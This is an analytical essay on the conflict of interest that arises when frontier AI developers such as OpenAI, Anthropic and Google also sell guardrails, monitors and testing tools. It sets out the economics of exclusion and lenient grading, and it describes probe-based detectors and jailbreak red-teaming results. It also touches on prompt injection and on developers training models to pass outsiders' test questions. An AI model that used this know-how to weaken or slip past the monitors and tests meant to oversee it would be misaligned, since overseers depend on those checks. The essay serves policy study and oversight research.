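# Conflicts of interest when AI developers also sell the tools that test and monitor AI

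## What AI developers sell for testing and monitoring AI, and where the conflict lies

Frontier developers, the largest of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Several also supply safety tools, which evaluate, filter or monitor an AI system for harmful, insecure or unreliable behaviour. Businesses use these tools to check software that often runs on the same developers' models. They can also buy tools from independent firms, which neither build frontier models nor belong to a company that does. Many of the independent tools need some access to a frontier developer's model or platform to work. The conflict of interest arises because the developer then supplies the independent firms and competes with them, while both sets of tools examine its models.

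### What a business buys

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task in several steps and acts on other software, for instance by looking up an order or sending an email. A business that deploys an agent usually pays the model's developer for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets the business's software send text to the model and receive answers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) explains that the alternative is an open-weight model, which the business can typically download, modify and run on its own machines.

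Testing comes before launch. OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation to its customers as a combination of test data, prompts, a choice of model and criteria for scoring the outputs. Ordinary software can apply some criteria, such as whether a reply contains a card number. Other criteria, such as whether a reply is misleading, require judgement, so a tester can use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's outputs. OpenAI advises customers who rebuild such a judge in a new tool to validate it before relying on it. Testers also attack the system to find its weaknesses, which is called red-teaming.

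Two other kinds of tool, guardrails and monitors, run once the agent is live. A guardrail is software that checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks any that break a rule. A monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that tracks an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that can cancel orders, an example adapted from the sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for programmers. When a customer asks for a cancellation, an input guardrail checks the message. The shop can make the model wait for the result, or it can save time by starting both at once and accept that the model's work may be wasted. Amazon's guardrail checks the message against all of the shop's policies in parallel. If the message breaches one of them, the customer gets a preset refusal and the system discards whatever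 the model produced, according to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS.

If the message passes, the model reads it and proposes a call to the shop's cancellation function. A guardrail attached to that function can check the order number. The shop can also require human approval, in which case OpenAI's software pauses before cancelling the order, saves the state of the run, and resumes from the same point once an employee has decided. The model then writes its reply, and an output guardrail checks the reply before it is sent to the customer. Throughout, the agent software records each step in a trace and sends the trace to the monitor.

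When several agents pass work along a chain, OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that writes the final answer. A shop that wants every cancellation checked therefore has to attach the check to the cancellation function.

Testing tools depend more on the model's developer than guardrails do. A testing tool needs access to the model, preferably the version that customers will use, at a price and speed that allow for many runs, so the developer can stop testing by refusing access. A guardrail reads text that passes through the customer's own software, and the developer can't easily keep it out. But the developer can control how convenient the guardrail is to use. Through its API, Google Cloud's guardrail, Model Armor, only detects violations, and the customer has to write the code that blocks them. The version built into Google's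 agent platform blocks them with no change to the customer's code, but it covers only Gemini, Google's own family of models. Customers who want automatic blocking for other companies' models can get it by routing their traffic through a separate Google gateway.

A monitor depends on the trace. OpenAI's agent software has a built-in component that processes traces. Documentation from Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, shows how to replace that component with Splunk's own in a single call. This is easy because OpenAI provides a connection for outside components. If OpenAI removed that connection or recorded fewer details in the trace, an outside monitor would get less information.

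Much therefore depends on who runs the control plane, the software layer that controls which agents exist and what each may access. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August 2026 survey in which 44 of 169 respondents expected a model provider's own service to run that layer by the end of the year, and 55 expected a mixture of the provider's software and outside software. Their most common worry about leaving control to a model provider was inflexibility across models and tools, chosen by 48. The sample was small and self-selected.

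### What the large developers offer

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each have a separate guardrail product. Google's, Model Armor, screens for harmful content, leaks of personal data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in text it will read. The first two million tokens a month are free and each further million costs $0.10, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. Google includes Model Armor in subscriptions to Gemini Enterprise, its AI package for companies, and advertises it for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's models as well as its own.

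Amazon charges for Bedrock Guardrails by use. The classic tier of its content filter costs about €0.26 per 1,000 units of text in AWS's European cloud, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*. Customers can also use Guardrails with models that Amazon does not host, and AWS gives OpenAI's models and Gemini as examples.

The Agent Security Index, an online directory of tools for securing AI agents, lists products from Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a service on its Azure cloud that detects prompt injection. A newer feature, still in preview, also scans what an agent's tools send back, and the index lists it for agents on Microsoft's Foundry platform. Meta offers Llama Guard and several related programs as free, open-source software, so customers can run them alongside another company's model.

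None of the 17 guardrails in the index is from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI instead includes filtering in its developer services. Its agent software has the guardrail functions in the shop example, and it runs a free moderation service that scores text and images for categories such as harassment, violence and self-harm. The service scores any text a customer submits, so it can technically be used on the output of other developers' models. Customers using OpenAI's models can also request the scores along with the answer. The service does not block anything, and OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy.

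OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that it would shut down Evals, its testing product, on 30 November, according to its *Deprecations* page. Evals could also test other companies' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* describes. OpenAI now recommends Promptfoo, an open-source program for testing and red-teaming whose maker it agreed to buy in March. Promptfoo's founders promised that it would keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Acquire Promptfoo to Secure Agentic AI*.

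Anthropic built Petri, an open-source program for auditing models, and has since handed it over to others. Humanloop, an independent startup that sold evaluation software, announced that it was joining Anthropic.

AI developers mostly sell monitoring as part of larger platforms. OpenAI's Frontier, a system for running a company's agents, includes evaluation, permissions and detailed logs, and OpenAI (2026) plans to build Promptfoo's security tests into it. Frontier accepts agents built by the customer or another vendor, but OpenAI's product page mentions only built-in safety tools, so it is unclear whether customers can use another vendor's. Amazon's equivalent, Bedrock AgentCore, covers building, testing and monitoring agents and lets customers choose among several companies' models, as VentureBeat noted in comparing it with Frontier. Google sends Model Armor's findings to its own security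 dashboard.

Most of the large developers' filtering and testing tools work with rivals' models, at least in some form, but the version that is free, included in a subscription or already switched on tends to be part of the developer's own platform.

### The independent suppliers

The Agent Security Index listed 102 tools in six categories on 20 November 2026. Besides guardrails, the categories are red-teaming and evaluation (16 tools), platforms that find and police a company's agents (23), gateways that control which outside tools an agent can reach (17), identity and permission systems (16), and audit and logging (13). Some independent suppliers are young specialists. Lasso Security, which sells guardrails and red-teaming, announced a $30 million funding round in September. Arize, Braintrust and Comet sell evaluation and monitoring together. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance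 Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) reports that Braintrust raised $80 million in February. Other suppliers are established network and security firms, such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fortinet, which have added AI filters to products that companies already use. There are also volunteer-scale open-source projects, some of them dormant.

Larger firms have bought many of the specialists. The index marks 28 of its 102 tools, including six of the 17 guardrails, as acquired or parent-owned. This is only a rough measure of how many independent tools have been bought, because the 102 include guardrails from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and because a tool can have a parent company without having been acquired. Check Point now owns Lakera's product, SentinelOne owns Prompt Security and F5 owns the former CalypsoAI. All three buyers are security or networking companies. Whiting adds that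 in 2026 the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse and Cisco bought Galileo. None of these buyers trains frontier models, so the tools remain independent of the companies that do. Promptfoo's sale and Humanloop's move to Anthropic are different, because they put evaluation specialists inside the companies whose models those specialists had been helping customers to test.

### How concentrated the supply of models is

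A developer's power over independent tools depends on how easily customers and toolmakers could switch to another model. The newest estimates come from *2026* (2026), a report on company AI spending by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. It puts Anthropic's share of company spending on model APIs at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%, compared with 40%, 27% and 21% a year earlier. The report draws on a poll of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, which the research firm Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September 2026, according to the Chinese business journalist 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

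Other measures give a different order. Marshall cites data from Ramp, a business payments company, showing that 43.8% of American businesses on its platform paid Anthropic in August and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Of the 162 companies in Marshall's own survey that named a main platform for building agents, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. An older survey by a16z, another venture capital firm, gave OpenAI about 56% of company spending. These sources measure different things, and none of them makes a single company's lead look secure. Menlo's figures still suggest that an independent toolmaker whose customers use rented models will mostly deal with the same two or three suppliers.

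Investments in other developers further reduce the number of toolmakers without a conflict of interest. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested billions in Anthropic. When Amazon's guardrail checks an Anthropic model, Amazon has a financial interest in that model even though it didn't build it.

### Two separate worries

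Self-preferencing means using control of one product to favour one's own product in a connected market. Ramzanali and Rajan apply the term to AI companies that use dominance in one layer of the industry to favour their own products, or disfavour competitors', in another. In the market for safety tools, a frontier developer could charge independent testers more for access, give its own monitor details that it leaves out of the traces it gives other companies, or include its guardrail in a subscription at a price that a specialist cannot match. 岳 reports Menlo's estimate that closed models cost about $0.70 per million tokens on average, seven times what Google charges to screen the same amount, so a company that sells both has little to lose by giving the screening away. Bundling can also be cheaper and more convenient for the customer, and it does not by itself show that anyone meant to exclude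 a rival.

Lenient grading means testing or reporting on a model in a way that makes it look safer than a disinterested tester would find it. Even without bad faith, a developer might choose tests that its model is known to pass, set the threshold for a failure too high, or rely on a judge that is too lenient.

The first worry is that a developer could shut out rival toolmakers and limit customers' choice. The second is that its results could be too lenient for customers and the public to trust. Either can occur without the other. A developer could shut out every independent tool and still sell an accurate one, or it could allow them all and publish flattering results about its own model. Prices, contract terms and technical access would reveal exclusion, while leniency shows up only when someone else tests the same model and gets a worse result. Exclusion can therefore make leniency worse,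 because it leaves fewer independent testers who could notice it.

Safety tools for customers should also be distinguished from the safety testing that a developer does for itself. The shop in the example wants to know whether its support agent will leak an address or cancel the wrong order. Before OpenAI releases a model, it evaluates the model under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and outside groups run their own evaluations. METR, for example, measures how long a task a model can complete, and SecureBio tests a model's knowledge of virology. OpenAI has given such groups early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, direct access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes these outside evaluations as additional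 evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards.

The shop buys none of this, and the shop's own test results do not affect the decision to release the model. If Google priced Model Armor to drive out a specialist, that would not show that Google had understated Gemini's dangers. A developer that wrote too favourable a safety report might still treat every independent guardrail fairly.

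## The view that supplying both creates a harmful conflict

Asad Ramzanali, Akhil Rajan and Tom Wheeler argue that the companies supplying AI models have become gatekeepers that compete with their own customers. Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Rajan is a law and doctoral student at Yale, and Wheeler once chaired the US Federal Communications Commission. They write about AI applications in general, with coding assistants as their main example. Extending their argument to safety tools works better for some tools than for others.

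### Gatekeepers that compete with their customers

A startup that makes a coding assistant usually rents a model, because training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developers that rent out the models also sell coding assistants. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) object to a developer using its control of the model to limit what other companies can build, though not to developers building applications. Ramzanali and Rajan say that a dominant developer has a "kill switch" over customers that become competitors, and that it can also slow a customer's service, which is harder to detect. Both works cite Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf, a coding startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy.

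Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) says developers are moving into their customers' markets because rival models are becoming more alike, which makes it hard to earn much from the model alone, and developers need income from applications to pay for their data centres. The article cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that investors would need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return. Safety tools are one source of such income. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, which scans software for vulnerabilities, in February 2026. OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo the following month.

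Developers' contracts could make this expansion risky for toolmakers. Brookings quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers from using its services to "build a competing product or service", and notes that this covers applications as well as models. A firm that uses Claude as the judge in its testing product could therefore breach the terms if Anthropic sold a similar product. The Google and OpenAI terms quoted in the article are narrower and only forbid customers from developing competing models.

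One objection is that no developer stays ahead long enough to have lasting power over its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short-lived leaders can still do damage, because small early advantages compound quickly when technology changes fast, and moving first can lead to lasting control of a market. This reply applies well to testing tools, because customers most want test results when a model is new. A toolmaker that gets access a month late may lose most of its sales for that model.

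Those who see a harmful conflict also cite a case in which a supplier favoured a partner, although it involved AI chips rather than models. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, found that a large cloud company had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a model developer it had partnered with.

The argument fits testing tools better than guardrails, since a tester cannot work without the model and a guardrail often can. It also overlooks that a testing tool evaluates the developer's main product, in addition to competing with the developer's own tools as a coding assistant does. TinyFish's *Who Owns the Trust Layer*, an article in a technology company's magazine, discusses this issue in relation to the Promptfoo purchase. It accepts that building tests into OpenAI's platform will lead to more testing, because many teams never set up a separate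 tool, but argues that the commercial incentives still deserve scrutiny.

### Raising rivals' costs

A developer that controls something its rivals need can gain from that control without cutting them off. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a dominant firm to harm its competitors. Under the older theory, predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up and then raises its prices. This is expensive, and the later profits are uncertain. A firm that instead raises its rivals' costs can gain immediately, because the rivals sell less and the dominant firm can raise its price or take a larger share of the market, even if no rival closes.

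Such a strategy can cost the dominant firm very little. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a compulsory product standard that the dominant firm already meets and its rivals do not. With AI models, a limit on requests per minute could have a similar effect. If a testing tool has to send 50,000 prompts to a model, lowering the limit from 500 prompts a minute to 50 lengthens the test from an hour and 40 minutes to almost 17 hours. The developer spends almost nothing, but the toolmaker's customers must wait until the next day to learn whether they can release an update. Besanson and Celani (2026) argue more generally in *The Inference Bottleneck* that AI suppliers can shut out competitors through slow responses, low capacity and high error rates without changing the price.

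Salop and Scheffman's model has one large firm that sets the price and many small firms that accept it. When the small firms' costs rise, they supply less at any given price, so the large firm can charge more for the same quantity. If the strategy leaves customers' overall demand unchanged, the price the large firm can charge rises by

rise in rivals' cost ÷ [1 + d ÷ (s × (1 − m))]

Here d is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, s is the percentage by which the small firms increase their supply for the same price rise, and m is the large firm's market share. The strategy is profitable if the large firm's price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose the large firm has half the market, d is 1 and s is 2. The expression in square brackets then equals 2, so adding $10 to the rivals' cost per unit lets the large firm charge $5 more. The large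 firm would gain if doing this added less than $5 to its own cost per unit, and would gain more if customers were less sensitive to price.

The market for safety tools does not match this model closely, because the products differ and some are free, so the formula can't be used to predict what a particular developer would gain. The general result depends less on those details. In a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1987) found that raising rivals' costs does not necessarily require market power in the classical sense. This matters for AI because the companies' market shares have shifted quickly.

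Higher costs for rivals are not enough to show harm. Salop and Scheffman ask whether conduct that excludes competitors is profitable for the dominant firm, injures rivals, and leaves consumers worse off. A request limit that stops spammers from overloading a service might not leave consumers worse off, because it makes the service more reliable. Ramzanali and Rajan also accept that a developer may slow or refuse service for legitimate reasons such as this.

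### When excluding a rival tool would pay

Whether excluding an independent tool is profitable depends on how many customers the developer would lose. In an invented example, 1,000 of a developer's customers use an independent safety tool. The developer earns a profit of $100,000 a year from each customer's use of its model, and would earn another $20,000 a year from each customer that used the developer's safety tool instead. The developer degrades the independent tool, and 300 customers switch to the developer's.

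The developer gains 300 × $20,000, or $6 million a year. But it loses $100,000 for each customer that responds by moving to another company's model, so exclusion is profitable only if fewer than 60 of the 1,000 customers leave.

The break-even point rises if the tool also helps the developer keep its model customers. Suppose using the tool makes each of the 300 customers ten percentage points less likely to change models that year, perhaps because they would have to rebuild their tests. The developer then keeps 30 customers it would otherwise have lost, worth $3 million, and breaks even at 90 departures instead of 60. A developer that gave its tool away would have only this second benefit and break even at 30.

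The Brookings article concedes the main weakness in the argument about exclusion, which is that customers can switch suppliers. Refusing to supply a competitor works only if the competitor has no good alternative, and an application maker that loses access to one leading model can move to another of similar quality or to a cheap open-weight model from China. But the article adds that there are only a few leading developers, and they might all refuse to supply competitors as they enter the same markets.

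The ability to switch models protects a testing tool less than it protects a coding assistant. A coding assistant can replace Claude with Gemini and keep serving the same customer, but a firm hired to test Claude can't test Gemini instead. It has to rely on its customers to complain or to change models themselves. If an outside tool becomes slow, they may conclude that the tool is badly made rather than blame the developer. Few of them would then leave the developer, so the exclusion in the example above would be profitable.

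### Biased advice

A developer can also favour its own tool by recommending it, or by switching it on before the customer has chosen. Economists study this as biased intermediation, in which buyers rely on an adviser with a stake in what they buy. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, note that an adviser that sells its own products has a clear incentive to steer buyers towards them. They suggest that the same may be true of default settings, such as Apple's choice of its own Safari as the iPhone's browser. Google's automatic blocking for Gemini agents gives Model Armor a comparable advantage over outside guardrails.

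In their model, bias can hurt or help buyers, depending on whether the seller's interests and the buyer's are "conflicting" or "congruent". They conflict when a seller earns more from each buyer by offering a worse deal, for example by charging a higher price. A seller that can count on the adviser's recommendation then has less need to offer a good deal, and the bias harms buyers. Interests are congruent when a better product also earns the seller more per buyer. The favoured seller then has an incentive to offer a better deal than its rival, and buyers can be better off than with unbiased advice.

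Both situations could arise with safety tools. If a guardrail that blocks more attacks makes customers willing to use a model for more of their work, the developer has good reason to improve the guardrail, and making it the default could help everyone. But if a test that finds more faults would cause customers to buy less of the model, the developer would earn more by supplying a worse test, and making that test the default would harm customers.

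A testing tool can also act as an adviser, because businesses use such tools to compare models before choosing one. The Next Web reports that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users, and developers had adopted it on the understanding that it did not belong to any one vendor. OpenAI now has an interest in the results of those comparisons. Anyone can inspect Promptfoo's code, which would make a crude bias towards OpenAI's models easier to find, but a bias in the company's choice of new tests to develop would be harder to see.

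### What Amazon's search results show

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside other companies' products, and controls the search results in which both appear. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) examined whether Amazon favours its own brands. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded what the shoppers saw. This produced 228,281 search results from 3,019 searches by 184 people.

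Within a given search, Amazon's brands appeared about 6.2 places higher than other products on average. Part of this gap arose because Amazon's brands tended to be cheaper and have more reviews. After the researchers accounted for price, ratings, delivery, availability and how well the product matched the search, a gap of 3.8 places remained. By comparison, products whose sellers had paid for advertising appeared about 6.6 places higher. The researchers also checked whether a preference for familiar names could explain the gap, but other major brands got no clear advantage.

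The study does not prove that Amazon rigged the ranking. The researchers could not see how often shoppers clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledge that this data might justify the higher positions. Waldfogel (2024) similarly criticizes this kind of test because a platform's own products may differ from others in important ways that outsiders cannot measure.

Favouritism does not necessarily harm shoppers either. In a later experiment, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay used the extension to hide Amazon's brands from some participants (*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, 2025). Those shoppers chose broadly similar products and did not search for longer. From the participants' choices, the researchers estimated that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay, by 5.4% in the categories studied.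 Moving the brands down the search results would also make shoppers slightly worse off, because some prefer those brands and benefit from finding them quickly. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

The experiment measured short-run effects, so it did not cover what happens when rivals stop improving their products or never enter the market, which is a large part of what Ramzanali and Wheeler fear. Safety tools are also harder to judge than ordinary purchases. Someone who buys batteries soon finds out whether they work, but a business can see the messages its guardrail blocks and still never learn about those it wrongly lets through. Its satisfaction with a default tool is therefore weaker evidence that the tool is good.

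### When lenient grading would pay

A developer that tests its own model gains from leniency if a flattering result brings in business and nobody finds out. Suppose that an accurate test would cost the developer $20 million in contracts that a lenient one would save, and that if outsiders exposed the leniency, the developer would lose $200 million through fines, refunds and customers who no longer trusted it.

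Leniency brings in $20 million and has an expected cost of p × $200 million, where p is the chance of exposure, so it pays when p is below 10%. If the developer would also lose the original contracts on exposure, the threshold falls to about 9%.

The $200 million includes only the developer's own losses. If a lenient test let through a fault that harmed a customer's clients or the wider public, the developer would not count that harm unless a court or regulator made it pay. Leniency could therefore be profitable for the developer and still cost society far more than $20 million.

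The conflict can weaken testing even if no one at the company makes this calculation. An employee might have to choose between two reasonable tests, one of which is easier to pass, or decide whether a borderline answer counts as a failure. If the sales team welcomes good results and nobody outside is likely to check, little stops employees from gradually favouring the more lenient option.

### How exclusion and leniency reinforce each other

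Independent tools make exposure more likely. Suppose five outside firms test the model, and each has a 3% chance of discovering that the developer's results are too favourable. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one firm discovers the problem is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. That is above the 10% threshold, so leniency is not worthwhile for the developer. If two of the firms lose their access or go out of business, the probability falls to about 9%, and leniency becomes worthwhile.

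Exclusion then has another benefit for the developer. With three outside testers, the expected cost of exposure is about $17.5 million, so leniency brings a net gain of $2.5 million that was not available before. If degrading rival tools also removed those two testers, the developer could lose another 25 model customers and still come out ahead. In practice, firms often use similar methods and miss the same faults, so losing two of them might matter less than this, though losing the only firm that tests differently might matter much more.

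A developer might also learn from the tests that outsiders run on its model. Ramzanali and Wheeler argue that developers should not use their customers' data to build copycat products. When the customer is a testing firm, the data that passes through the developer's systems can include the firm's test questions. The developer could use them to copy the firm's product, or to train its model to do well on those particular questions, which would make the outside test less likely to reveal a problem.

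A company normally has good reason to want other firms to make useful additions to its product. Economists call two products complements when people use them together and improving one increases demand for the other. For example, a printer company benefits if another firm sells better paper. Similarly, a good guardrail makes a model safer to use, so the model's developer can gain from it even if another company sells it. The developer therefore has a reason not to exclude outside toolmakers.

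Unlike most complements, an accurate test can reduce demand for the product it examines. A bank that sees a bad result may delay using the model, use it for fewer tasks or choose a competitor's, although a good result may persuade a cautious bank to use it. In the earlier example, the developer makes $20,000 from each customer that uses its tool and $100,000 from each that uses its model. If accurate results led more than one in five of the tool's customers to abandon the model, and attracted no new ones, the developer would lose money by selling the test. It would lose even more if an independent firm sold the test, because it would not receive the $20,000.

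The size of this conflict depends on the model. A developer with an unusually safe model benefits from credible outside tests, which can show customers that its model is safer than rivals' models. A developer that can fix a fault quickly may also welcome an accurate test, particularly if it gets the results before its customers do. The incentive to exclude testers or grade leniently is strongest when the model has a serious fault that the developer can't fix before customers decide what to buy.

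## The view that integration makes AI safer and competition limits abuse

Defenders of integration start from the premise that a developer gains from good guardrails, whoever makes them. The law professor Jonathan Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that regulators are moving against AI companies before anyone has shown harm to competition. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, takes a similar position in *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*. Barnett writes mainly about partnerships between large technology companies and model developers, and ICLE about chatbots and agents, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to safety tools.

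### Why excluding toolmakers might gain nothing

The central economic argument is that a monopolist can collect its monopoly profit only once. Suppose one developer has the only model worth using, the model costs nothing to run, and a customer values it together with a guardrail at $120 a month. Many firms can supply a guardrail for $20, and competition keeps the price at that level. The developer can then charge $100 for the model.

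If the developer shuts out the guardrail makers, it can sell its model and its own guardrail together for $120. Supplying the guardrail costs it $20, so it still keeps $100. The customer will not pay more than $120 for the pair, however the developer splits the price between them.

Excluding outside guardrails could even lose the developer money. If its own guardrail were worse than the outsiders', so that the package was worth only $110, the developer would keep $90. If it could make a guardrail for $15, it would earn an extra $5, but it could earn the same $5 by selling the guardrail for $20 alongside everyone else's.

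Barnett traces this reasoning to the Chicago School, whose scholars criticised American courts from the 1950s onwards for counting the same monopoly profit twice. On this view, a company that bundles two products probably has a motive other than extra monopoly profit, such as protecting quality or cutting costs. The reasoning applies better to guardrails than to tests, because an accurate test can make customers less willing to pay for the model.

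### When exclusion does pay

The result changes if the independent tool makes it easier to switch models. Suppose a second model becomes available for $30 and is worth $110 to the customer when used with a guardrail. A customer who switched and paid $20 for the guardrail would come out $60 ahead. To keep its customers, the first developer has to leave them at least as well off, so it can charge no more than $40.

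That assumes the guardrail works with both models. If the customer relied on the first developer's guardrail, and moving its rules to another tool would cost the equivalent of $15 a month, the developer could raise its price by $15 without losing the customer. Removing the independent guardrail would then be profitable. Customers who expected this might demand a discount at the start, which would reduce the developer's gain.

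A limit on the price of the model also changes the result. If a long contract or a regulator held the model's price at $60 in the original example, the developer could drive out the other guardrail makers, charge $60 for its own guardrail, and recover the missing $40. The economist Joseph Farrell and the law professor Philip Weiser list this exception as Baxter's Law (*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, 2003). Competition from rival models does not have the same effect, because customers can compare the price of the whole package. Such competition might have that effect if customers compared only the advertised price per token.

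Exclusion can also protect a monopoly from future entrants. A toolmaker might build a model itself, or another entrant might use its guardrail instead of having to build one. Suppose that leaving the toolmakers in business raised the chance of a new model entering by 20 percentage points, and that entry would force the developer's price down from $100 to $40. The expected loss from entry would be 20% of $60, or $12. A developer with a poor guardrail would lose only $10 a month per customer by excluding better ones, as above, so it would do better to exclude them.

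Barnett accepts this last exception and gives Microsoft as the example. Netscape's web browser threatened the position of Windows. Microsoft included its own browser in Windows at no extra charge and made near-exclusive agreements with the main distributors, which made it more expensive for Netscape to reach users. Barnett adds that such conduct harms competition only if the excluded firm is at least as efficient as the one excluding it.

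Easier switching looks like the most relevant exception for safety tools. Several developers sell capable models, so customers have alternatives, and tools such as Promptfoo help them compare the models.

### Removing the second mark-up

Integration can lower prices when both products carry a high margin. Farrell and Weiser recount French economist Augustin Cournot's 1838 argument about two monopolists whose products people use together. Suppose one company sells the only model and another sells the only guardrail, which costs $20 to supply. At a combined price of $80, 60 customers buy the pair, and each $1 increase reduces that number by one.

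A company that owned both would charge $80 and earn a profit of $60 on each of 60 customers, or $3,600. Two separate companies would each add a mark-up of $40, because each ignores the profit the other loses when a customer leaves. The combined price would be $100, only 40 customers would buy, and the companies would earn $3,200 between them. Integration would therefore benefit both the companies and their customers.

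This argument conflicts with the previous one if guardrail makers sell at cost, as in the first example, because they then have no mark-up to remove. Businesses can already choose among many guardrails, including free ones, so the saving is probably small for ordinary filtering and larger for specialised testing with few suppliers. The developer can also achieve the saving without excluding anyone, by offering its own tool at a low price and letting customers use another.

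### A platform's interest in good complements

Farrell and Weiser argue more broadly that even a monopolist has reason to support the products that people use with its own. In their example, each user values a games console at $100 if competing studios make the games, but at only $70 if one company controls them all. A console maker that took over the games market and earned $20 per user there would lose $30 per user on the console. If adding its own games instead raised the console's value to $105, the company would profit by joining the market without shutting out rival studios.

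Openness can also attract customers from rivals. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the European research centre CERRE, notes that platforms may set themselves apart by how open they are. A developer could win cautious businesses by letting them choose their own monitor.

For safety tools, though, the argument depends on whether customers can tell a good tool from a bad one. Farrell and Weiser observe that where buyers cannot judge quality, poor suppliers may spoil the market, and the platform owner may then be right to restrict who can enter. This could justify a developer approving only some guardrails. But if customers can't recognise a better guardrail, they won't pay more for a model that has one, and the developer loses much of its incentive to keep the best guardrails available.

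Farrell and Weiser also doubt that a platform owner will treat outsiders as well as its own division. The owner is unlikely to share information as freely with outsiders, and it can easily favour its own products in how it designs its connections or times new releases. Some companies have responded by leaving the second market. The handheld computer maker Palm separated its software business from its hardware, perhaps partly to reassure the other manufacturers that used its software. Anthropic's transfer of Petri, its auditing program, to others could offer similar reassurance.

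### Detectors that read the model's internal signals

The technical case for integration is easier to demonstrate than the economic one. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in those numbers that tend to accompany harmful requests. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

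probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. The weights w and the constant b come from training on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, and the function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. A probe reading all of its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate small detector model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

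Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, built a two-stage system to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every conversation as Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second detector, adapted from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and the answer. The system then decides whether to block the answer by combining the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

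The researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, without letting it act on its results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic's first version refused. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation fell from 23.7% to about 1%, with the new figure based on traffic to a larger model, Claude Opus 4.

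Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts against a version of the earlier design. This is limited evidence of improvement because the difference could be due to chance. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and if attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The reduction in cost is much better established.

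Google has had similar results with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes detected malicious requests about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when used as a detector, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes into use on Gemini. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers changed the design, and the new methods did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

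### What outsiders lack

An independent firm that uses a model through an ordinary API receives text and cannot see the model's activations. It can build a probe for an open-weight model, but for Claude or Gemini it needs the developer's help. It also starts later than the developer, because each model needs its own probe and the developer can train one before the model is released.

This complicates Barnett's condition that the excluded firm must be equally efficient. A guardrail that reads only text may well be slower and more expensive than a developer's probe, partly because the developer has chosen not to share the activations. The guardrail's lower efficiency therefore doesn't show that its disappearance would do no harm. A developer could narrow the gap by returning a probe's score with each answer, or by letting outsiders train probes on its systems.

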